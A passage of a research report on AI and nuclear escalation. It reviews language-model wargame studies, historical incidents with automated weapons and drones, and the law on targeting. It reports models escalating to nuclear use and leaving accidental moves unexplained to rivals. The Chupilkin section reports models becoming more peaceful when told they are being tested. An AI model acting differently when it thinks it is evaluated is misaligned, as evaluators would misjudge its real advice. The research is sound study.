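| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accounts of the study differ on what its best-known figure, 95 percent, measures. Panda and Reddie use it both for games in which at least one side made nuclear signals and for games with nuclear use, while others use it only for nuclear use. In the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95 percent, or 20 of 21. Payne also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 percent of games. The one game without it must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling.

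Nuclear use was very common in these games, but the second figure, 95 percent, is an upper limit because it appears to count every game that reached limited nuclear use or any higher rung. Two of the higher rungs are threats against cities, and the simulation sometimes raised a move to a higher rung by accident. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and none later included a nuclear attack, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent, before allowing for accidents.

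### Deadlines, scoring and accidents

Nine games had no deadline other than the 40-turn limit on every game, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude won six of six open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2.

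This matters for anyone testing a model, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safe in the open-ended games alone. But the deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had more desperate stories. In one, the briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the other faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

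The scoring also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher rung, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but there was no penalty for civilian deaths. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds alarming. Under this scoring, though, a side that conceded lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much.

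The accidents in Payne's simulation are closer to the problem of autonomous weapons. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level move, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three rungs, and only the model that made the move learned that this was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted the models to consider telling their rivals that a move had been a mistake, but none did, and the rivals interpreted these moves as deliberate. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidental increases from lower rungs, and Gemini made the only deliberate one.

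This resembles the fear that a government will mistake a malfunction for an action someone ordered. But the rivals were often reasonable to assume that a move was deliberate, because accidents affected only about 7 percent of moves and Claude's actions above the lowest levels of escalation were usually more aggressive than it had announced. A government with a record of bluffing would have the same trouble persuading an adversary that its drone had malfunctioned.

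### Simulations with less escalation

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results but did not get them at first. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the models set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

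The analysts ran each version only a few times, so chance could account for some of the difference. Payne also gave the models a menu of moves and a contest to win, while the analysts' game had neither, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the 95 percent figure applies to language models in general.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample, about 380,000 answers from eight models to test questions from CSIS and the company Scale AI. Each model answered every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models advised a nuclear-armed state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. They advised threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and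 using them in under 2 percent.

The contrast with Payne comes partly from what each study counts. His games averaged almost 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). A model that seldom recommends a nuclear strike in any one answer could therefore still be dangerous over a long crisis. But 47 percent is well below even the lower estimate of 81 percent for Payne's games, so the difference in what the studies count explains only part of the gap.

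The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and in 24 percent of cases the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked a model only once could mistake one of several possible answers for its consistent advice. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

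### Whether a prompt can reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that users can control much of this behaviour with better instructions. They replayed a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and asked it to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it does not show whether the more restrained advice was good.

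In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a full-scale war. The average answer was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

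The change in the models' reasons for restraint was less reassuring. The sentence reduced the influence of the war's chance of success but did not clearly increase the relative weight on civilian deaths. It is also unclear whether the models reacted to the idea of a test or to the mention of human values. If they reacted to the idea of a test, evaluations will make models look more peaceful than they are when advising a government.

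Prompts can also increase escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that language about coercion in the prompt raised the overall escalation rate from 10.7 to 28.6 percent. The rate rose in all eight models. Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects when they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. The largest was an increase of 8 percentage points, for the Chinese model DeepSeek. A careful prompt could therefore help limit escalation, but a frightened official may describe the crisis in terms that make the model more likely to escalate.

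### The model, its training text or the rules

Researchers disagree about whether escalation comes from the models themselves, their training text or the games they play. Differences between models are easy to show. In the same scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suspects that training with human ratings made GPT-5.2 avoid escalation unless defeat looks certain, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data and methods.

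Panda and Reddie emphasise the text that models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the public record. A model trained on this material would learn more about making threats than about backing down.

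An experiment with different languages gives this idea some support. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In another test, with English prompts, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and the model's Japanese reasoning referred to the moral consequences of a strike, although the prompt never mentioned them.

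However, five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language. The models have probably learned from much of the same public text, so that text alone cannot explain why they differ. By itself, the instruction to reason in English also raised Claude's launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, as much as changing the language did.

The best evidence on the effect of the rules comes from a much simpler game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, with any attack ending the game. Across four models, 65 percent of games ended in war when the players did not know how many rounds there would be. When they knew there would be exactly ten, every game ended in war. In the last round, neither player has future cooperation to protect, so attacking looks best. A player who expects an attack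 in round ten has a reason to attack in round nine, and so on back to the first round. Letting the players exchange messages in games of unknown length reduced the share that ended in war to 42.5 percent.

Only the players' knowledge of the ending changed, so this result makes it more likely that deadlines caused some of the escalation in Payne's games. The result may also reflect the training text, since reasoning backwards from the last round is a standard textbook argument. League and Dawson saw models repeat their training text more crudely in their Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation.

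League and Dawson propose separating the explanations by testing one fixed version of a model in one scenario. The model would choose moves from a menu in some runs and write freely in others. In each format, it would be assigned a goal in some runs and choose its own in the rest. About 80 runs of each of the four combinations would usually be enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 20 to 40 percent. If nuclear use appeared only with an assigned goal, in both formats, the goal would be the main cause. If it stayed high in all four combinations, the model or its training would be the more likely cause. A further comparison should remove the territorial reward for choosing the higher rung.

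Repeating the experiment with other models would show how much the results depend on the model. Testing the effect of the training text is harder, because companies rarely disclose it and later training alters its effects. Researchers could train one copy of a publicly downloadable model on additional works about coercion and another on works about negotiation and ending wars, then put both through the same crisis. So far, the evidence is strongest for the effect of the game's rules. In Chupilkin's two-player games, Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked when the number of rounds was unknown, but all its games ended in war when it knew there would be ten.

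## Incidents involving drones and automated weapons

Since 1988, governments have had to respond to several incidents in which an automated weapon killed people by mistake, or one side attacked or lost drones. Unlike a wargame, a real incident cannot be rerun with a crew on board or a slower weapon to see what would have changed.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

The American cruiser *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis has automatic settings for defence against fast missiles, but on 3 July 1988 it only supplied information, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

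The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after the plane took off, the ship fired two missiles, which destroyed the plane nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He found that the Vincennes' crew had misinterpreted the Aegis data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at a fighter's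 speed.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attributed the mistake partly to the stress of the gunboat fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him as saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. By this account, Rogers needed proof that the plane was harmless and had only minutes to get it. A human in the loop offers little protection when the rule requires such proof. An autonomous weapon with the same rule might have fired too, even if it had read the altitude correctly.

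Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down on purpose, but Fogarty's team rejected the claim. The ship's sophistication probably made it harder for Iranians to believe the shootdown was a mistake. The United States expressed regret and offered compensation to the victims' families. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew an officer's reprimand. Iran took its complaint to the United Nations and did not attack American forces in response. Two weeks after the shootdown, it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its eight-year war with Iraq.

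Iran was exhausted and losing ground to Iraq, which probably explains its restraint better than American regret does, since Iran did not believe the shootdown was an accident. Some historians think Iran's leaders saw the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war fully, which gave them another reason to stop fighting. If so, mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack helped end the war, because Iran was much weaker than the United States. A nuclear-armed state that drew the same conclusion would have more ways to retaliate.

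Delayed revenge is also hard to rule out. Western investigators at first suspected that Iran had commissioned the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie that December, though a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. The Pentagon's public account of the shootdown in 1988 left out that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which Crowe acknowledged in 1992.

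### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft, 2003

In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system operated with more autonomy than Aegis had on the *Vincennes*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode the computer fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". An engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades described it for CNAS (2017) as one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

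On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's account, an officer responding to a false missile track had ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire, but they fired because they were in automatic mode.

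Between those two shootdowns, an American Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot thought an enemy was about to shoot at him and destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt. The incident was a small version of the escalation that theorists fear, in which an automated system treats a harmless aircraft as a threat and the pilot attacks in response. The pilot had no time to contact anyone, and an agreement between governments would not have helped him.

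Britain and the United States treated the shootdowns as accidents and investigated them. Neither suspected the other of hostile intent, so the case can't show how a rival would have reacted, but it is better evidence on why such systems fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, released a summary but kept the full report secret. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, MIT Technology Review reported. According to SpaceNews, the summary recommended giving operators a greater role in choosing targets.

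Automation was not the only cause of the Patriot friendly fire incidents. The systems that identify friendly aircraft worked poorly, and the batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), also listed training as a cause. For 12 years the operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles and lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. The coalition had also deployed 62 batteries against an Iraqi missile force that was weaker than intelligence had suggested.

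This last point helps explain how a reliable system could produce such a bad record. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,000. But Patriots appear to have shot down only nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Two of the 11 targets they shot down were therefore friendly, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18 percent for the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft. When real targets are rare, a weapon that almost never misjudges an aircraft can still be wrong in nearly one shot in five. Autonomous weapons patrolling in a crisis would have the same problem, because most of the ships and aircraft they met would not be attacking.

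### Iran and the American Global Hawk, 2019

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile crew shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large, unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone could follow a programmed route, but people on the ground supervised it, and no autonomous weapon was involved. The case is relevant because it shows how two governments reacted when the aircraft shot down had no one on board.

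Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries for that evening, then called them off about ten minutes before they were due. He later said that a general had estimated 150 Iranian deaths, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers and imposed new sanctions. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby.

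Trump had approved the strikes knowing that no American had died, so The World goes too far in attributing the lack of a wider war to the fact that the aircraft was a drone. He cited the expected Iranian deaths as his reason for changing his mind, although he might have found those deaths more acceptable if Iran had killed a crew. He had also campaigned against wars in the Middle East, his advisers disagreed, and he suggested publicly that an Iranian officer might have fired without proper authority.

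Events six months later support the idea that a death matters. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Within two days the United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia, and on 3 January it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. By then, though, tension had been building for half a year, and a crowd had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad.

The World also cites Turkey, which shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian bomber the next month. Moscow did not respond to the loss of the drone but retaliated with air strikes after the loss of the bomber. This difference is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which officers retaliated less for the loss of a drone. But Russia never admitted that the drone was its own, and rebels in Syria killed one of the bomber's airmen as he parachuted down. The comparison therefore cannot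 separate the effect of the drone having no crew from the effects of Russia's denial and the airman's death.

In more recent incidents, NATO has been more willing to fire on Russian drones than on crewed aircraft. NATO members typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. Russia also sends drones to places where it rarely sends pilots. Lin-Greenberg describes these drone incursions and shootdowns as new rungs on the escalation ladder. Neither side has escalated much further so far, but shooting between nuclear-armed opponents is now more common.

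### Drones between India and Pakistan, 2025

Of these cases, only the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan involved two nuclear-armed states using drones against each other. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, and four days of fighting followed.

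Humans chose the targets for most of the weapons. Pakistan mainly sent cheap, basic drones, along with some armed Turkish models, and no public evidence suggests that any of them selected targets autonomously. India used two types of Israeli loitering munition, the Harpy and the Harop, against Pakistani air defence radars. The Harpy needs no operator. The Harop normally sends video to an operator, who selects the target, but it can also home in on a radar signal.

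If India did use the Harpy, the strike was the closest any nuclear power has come to an autonomous attack on another. Indian press reports name both the Harpy and the Harop, but the two are closely related, and debris consistent with either does not show how the weapon was set. A radar is an unusually easy target for a machine to recognise, because it broadcasts its own signal and few civilian objects resemble it.

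India also used AI to find targets. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, relay an Indian officer's claim that the system was 94 percent accurate, but do not explain how the army measured this. If each identification had an independent 6 percent chance of being wrong and nobody checked them, a list of 11 targets would have about an even chance of including at least one mistake. People presumably did check them, which would make the system a decision aid rather than a weapon.

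The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives a careful early chronology. Ladwig's *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026) adds military historian Adrien Fontanellaz's estimates of drone numbers. The table combines both sources, using Indian dates.

| Time | Main attacks | Reported scale and results |
|---|---|---|
| Early 7 May | India strikes nine sites with missiles, glide bombs, artillery and drones | Pakistan reports 40 civilians dead and shoots down up to four Indian aircraft |
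| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan sends drones against 15 places in India | More than 300 drones, with little damage |
| Morning of 8 May | India attacks air defence radars with loitering munitions | Activity at about 11 sites, four soldiers wounded and a radar near Lahore damaged |
| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan sends a second wave and India hits four air defence sites | About 600 Pakistani drones; India claims one radar destroyed |
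| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan fires ballistic missiles and larger drones; India strikes air bases and radars with cruise missiles and other weapons | At least 11 Pakistani sites hit; India admits limited damage at four places |
| Afternoon of 10 May | Ceasefire | Military commanders agree terms by hotline |

Pakistan denied sending any drones until the last night. As a result, few Pakistanis saw India's attacks on radars on 8 May as a response. India described the attacks as "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's. Pakistan's chief military spokesman replied that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who suspected that their side had sent drones could see an imbalance, since Pakistan had aimed at fairly small cities and India had answered with attacks around Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest.

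Such a denial is easier with drones, because nobody can capture and interview the pilot of a cheap drone and the wreckage of hundreds of them takes time to identify. The denial may have spared Pakistan's leaders some blame abroad, but it also prevented India from showing the Pakistani public that its response matched Pakistan's attack and did not exceed it. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before.

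### A limited step or a wider fight

Several facts suggest that drones gave both governments a limited military option. After losing aircraft on 7 May, India suspended crewed operations for two days, according to the Air and Space Power Centre's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*. Neither side sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace at any point. Drones let both air forces keep fighting without risking a pilot's death or capture, and they did little damage. Even the largest Pakistani drone that investigators have identified carries a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of an Indian cruise missile's.

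Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) places drones in a "murky middle ground" between artillery fire, which the two armies often exchange in Kashmir, and ballistic missiles, which might be a prelude to nuclear use. Neither military reacted to the nightly drone raids with extreme alarm. A Pakistani analyst, Ahmad (2026), likewise describes drones as a weapon with a lower political threshold, and experts interviewed for the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025) called their role limited and symbolic. Fewer than 200 people died in the conflict, more than 50 of them from shelling near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

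Others argue that this low threshold widened the fighting. The Diplomat (2025) describes how drones encouraged limited action that triggered a cycle of retaliation. Ladwig calls drones a "central escalatory dynamic". The estimated number of Pakistani drones doubled from the first night to the second. Indian accounts list attacks on 15 places on 7 May and 36 the next day, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*.

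The drones also changed what each side could do next. Pakistan's drone raids forced India to switch on radars, which exposed their positions. India's loitering munitions damaged radars that protected Pakistan from air attack. Brookings warns that a government may interpret strikes on its air defences as preparation for a deeper attack. That interpretation would have been correct on 8 May, because two nights later India hit air bases across Pakistan, and the loss of radars helped its weapons get through.

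Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said the leadership decided to strike "where it would hurt" after "relentless attacks" by drones. This is the strongest evidence that the drone exchange led to the major attack that followed, although an official defending such an attack has a strong incentive to call it a response. The Indian Air Force may also have wanted to recover from its losses on 7 May, and attacking radars was an obvious first step.

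The Stimson Center suggests that the fighting could have ended on 7 May. India had punished the militant groups it blamed, and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, so each had a success to show its public. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that shooting down the jets was not enough to deter another attack. Without drones, they might have stopped there, or they might have gone straight to ballistic missiles. In the February 2019 crisis, the two air forces used crewed aircraft, and the main exchange lasted two days. Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and his release helped end the crisis. Shooting down a drone leaves no prisoner to return, but the 2019 crisis also had a smaller opening strike and a different military balance, so the comparison proves little about the effect of drones.

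Drones seem to have made each night of fighting less deadly but prolonged the fighting over more nights. This fits Leys's prediction of more frequent but milder clashes, except that these clashes built on one another over three nights and ended in strikes with much larger weapons.

### Nuclear worries and the ceasefire

Early on 10 May 2025, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base, which is near Pakistan's army headquarters and a little over a kilometre from the offices that plan its nuclear operations. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials and officers from the two countries. Former Indian officers told her that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities. She still considers it the crisis's most serious risk of inadvertent escalation, because Pakistan could have seen it as a threat to its nuclear command.

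Accounts differ on whether India also struck a suspected nuclear storage site near Sargodha. In May 2025 the Stimson Center found minimal evidence for the rumour, and the Indian Air Force denied it. Ladwig, citing Fontanellaz, reports that later satellite images confirmed strikes on the entrances to an underground complex near the Sargodha air base. The complex reputedly holds some of Pakistan's warheads, but Ladwig adds that there is no evidence that India aimed at the warheads themselves.

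American officials were alarmed before any of these strikes. On the evening of 9 May in South Asia, Vice President JD Vance telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi after receiving what CNN called "alarming intelligence". McClafferty cites an August 2025 Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence that day suggested India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, which raised fears of nuclear escalation. Before that report appeared, the Stimson Center thought Washington might have seen preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. In any of these accounts, missiles or nuclear weapons worried the United States more than two nights of drone attacks had.

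On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister denied that there would be one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to both governments, and the two military operations chiefs agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon. Pakistan credited American diplomacy, while India maintained that the deal was bilateral and that Pakistan had asked for it.

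McClafferty concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Nobody has identified a step that began with a malfunction, which counts against the idea that accidents are the main danger with drones, at least when people control them. This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, though, and could reflect a few days of luck. Her interviewees also worried that each side now believes it managed the escalation well, and one said the next confrontation "will not start from zero".

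In March 2022, an unarmed Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. India took two days to admit publicly that it had launched the missile by mistake. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. This is the clearest real case of a nuclear-armed state accepting a rival's malfunction as an accident. But it happened in peacetime, and the missile killed nobody. Had it happened during the fighting on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to wait two days for an explanation.

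### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases, 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked part of Russia's nuclear bomber force with 117 small drones, launched from trucks it had smuggled into Russia. Operators in Ukraine chose the targets and guided the semi-autonomous drones over Russian mobile networks. The drones struck bombers at several bases, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

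Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but which Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Kyiv saw the bombers as part of the conventional war, while Moscow also saw them as part of its nuclear deterrent. Theorists of inadvertent escalation worry about this kind of overlap. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack that threatens its nuclear forces' ability to retaliate.

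Russia's defence ministry called the operation a terrorist attack and admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases. Vladimir Putin told Trump by telephone that he would have to respond. On the night of 5–6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, which its defence ministry described as retaliation.

It is difficult to tell how much of that attack was a response to the bomber raid. Russia had launched 472 drones at Ukraine the night before the raid, a record at the time. It was already fighting a full-scale conventional war, so it had few conventional ways left to show unusual anger. A government at peace that lost ten bombers to a surprise attack would have to choose between starting a war and accepting the loss.

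Russia probably did not escalate to nuclear use because the raid did not endanger its ability to retaliate. Most of its long-range nuclear warheads are on missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, which the Ukrainian drones did not threaten. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow did not have to fear that the raid was the start of a nuclear first strike. An American or Chinese attack on the same aircraft would have raised that fear immediately.

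Russia had also had time to get used to such attacks. Ukrainian drones struck the Engels bomber base in December 2022 and an early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024. Russia continued to fight a conventional war after each strike, and each made it harder to believe that inland nuclear sites were safe from attack. The raid is therefore decent evidence that a nuclear power can tolerate a semi-autonomous attack on some of its bombers, but much weaker evidence that it would tolerate one in the first hours of a crisis.

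### What the record leaves out

None of the five cases led to nuclear use, but if each such incident had a 45 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing five in a row without one (0.55⁵). No serious analyst thinks the risk is that high, but five cases without nuclear use are too few to rule out a risk that any government would find intolerable. The cases are also not closely comparable, since one was between allies, two were between the United States and a state without nuclear weapons, and one was part of a long war.

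Much of the key evidence is secret. Only a summary of the main Patriot report is public, and the Vincennes inquiry was published with names and passages removed. India has not released the settings of its loitering munitions or the orders that governed them. In most of these cases historians also lack the adversary's internal records, so claims about how Iran, Pakistan or Russia understood an attack rest largely on public statements written for an audience.

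Another problem is that researchers study visible events such as shootdowns. If a drone's pictures reassure a president that an enemy is not preparing to attack, there is no incident to study. Lin-Greenberg makes a similar point about the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The Soviets captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg argues that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. He may be right, but there is no way to check, and a president with drones might also have ordered many more flights.

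No well-documented incident in 2026 appears to have involved one nuclear-armed state using an autonomous or AI-directed weapon against another. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question. Aegis, the Patriot, the Harpy and, in one of its modes, the Harop could all attack without a person choosing the target, but in these cases only the Patriot is known to have done so. It killed allies, who forgave the mistake. India's loitering munitions may also have found their own targets, but they attacked radars during a conflict already under way. Pakistan publicly complained about India's aggression, not about whether a person had picked each target.

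## The law on targets at sea and targets inland

Under international law, too, who or what picked a target matters less than what the target was and how much care the attacker took. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the general law of armed conflict already applies to them. That law differs between land and sea. Most of the rules on attacking inland targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The rules on attacking ships come from older treaties, custom and manuals written by groups of experts. These rules bind each side whether or not it was entitled to go to war.

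### Attacking targets on land

Article 48 of the Protocol requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives, a duty known as distinction. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A fighter jet meets the first condition by its nature. A school meets it by its use for as long as soldiers have a headquarters there. An attacker who is unsure whether soldiers are using a school must presume that they are not.

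Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, such as bombing a whole district because it contains several separate military targets. Its rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand rather than on how many people it kills, so an attack that kills many people may be legal if nobody could have foreseen their presence.

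Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Once an autonomous weapon is beyond radio contact, its operators can't carry out this last duty, even if a satellite image shows them that refugees have stopped beside the target.

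The Belfer Center study of autonomous weapons for Taiwan, by Eric Rosenbach, Ethan Lee and Bethany Russell, expects AI models to interpret and apply the law by themselves in such conditions. It proposes training them on simulated attacks that military lawyers have reviewed, so that the software would incorporate the Pentagon's reading of the law. The Pentagon's law of war manual, by contrast, treats the law as imposing duties on people, not weapons. On that view, a drone no more judges proportionality than an artillery shell does, so the commander has to judge before launch whether every attack the drone might make would be lawful. This is manageable when the drone operates over one valley for 20 minutes, but close to impossible when it operates over a province for two days.

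Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have joined the Protocol: Russia, China, Britain, France and North Korea. The United States and Pakistan signed it but have not ratified it, and India and Israel did not sign. It applies as a treaty only between states that have accepted it, so it would not formally govern a war between the United States and China, or between India and Pakistan. In a war between Russia and NATO, it would bind Russia and Britain towards each other, but not Russia and the United States.

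These gaps matter less than they seem to, because distinction, proportionality and precautions are also customary law, which binds every state. The disputes are over details, such as the presumption that a doubtful target is civilian. American lawyers long questioned that presumption, but a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's manual required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain and France declared when they joined the Protocol that its new rules do not govern nuclear weapons.

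Some inland rules are simple enough for a machine to follow. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of the sites with their coordinates. A programmer could enter those coordinates as places a drone may never strike. But a drone can't use such a list to determine which houses have soldiers in them on a given morning.

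### Attacking targets at sea

Under Article 49(3) of the Protocol, the rules above cover any attack on a target on land, including one from a ship or aircraft, and any attack at sea that may affect civilians on land. They do not otherwise change the law of naval warfare. The land rules therefore apply when a drone launched from a destroyer attacks an air base in Fujian. If the same drone sinks a Chinese frigate in the middle of the Taiwan Strait, the naval rules apply, but the land rules apply again if the frigate is moored in Xiamen harbour, with homes and a ferry terminal nearby.

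For operations at sea, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, while the land rules require all feasible precautions. According to the official Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, the standard at sea is slightly less demanding. The *San Remo Manual*, which naval and legal experts completed in 1994, narrows the difference by calling for all feasible measures at sea as well. It is not a treaty, but navies use it widely. The US Naval War College published a newer manual, the *Newport Manual*, in 2023.

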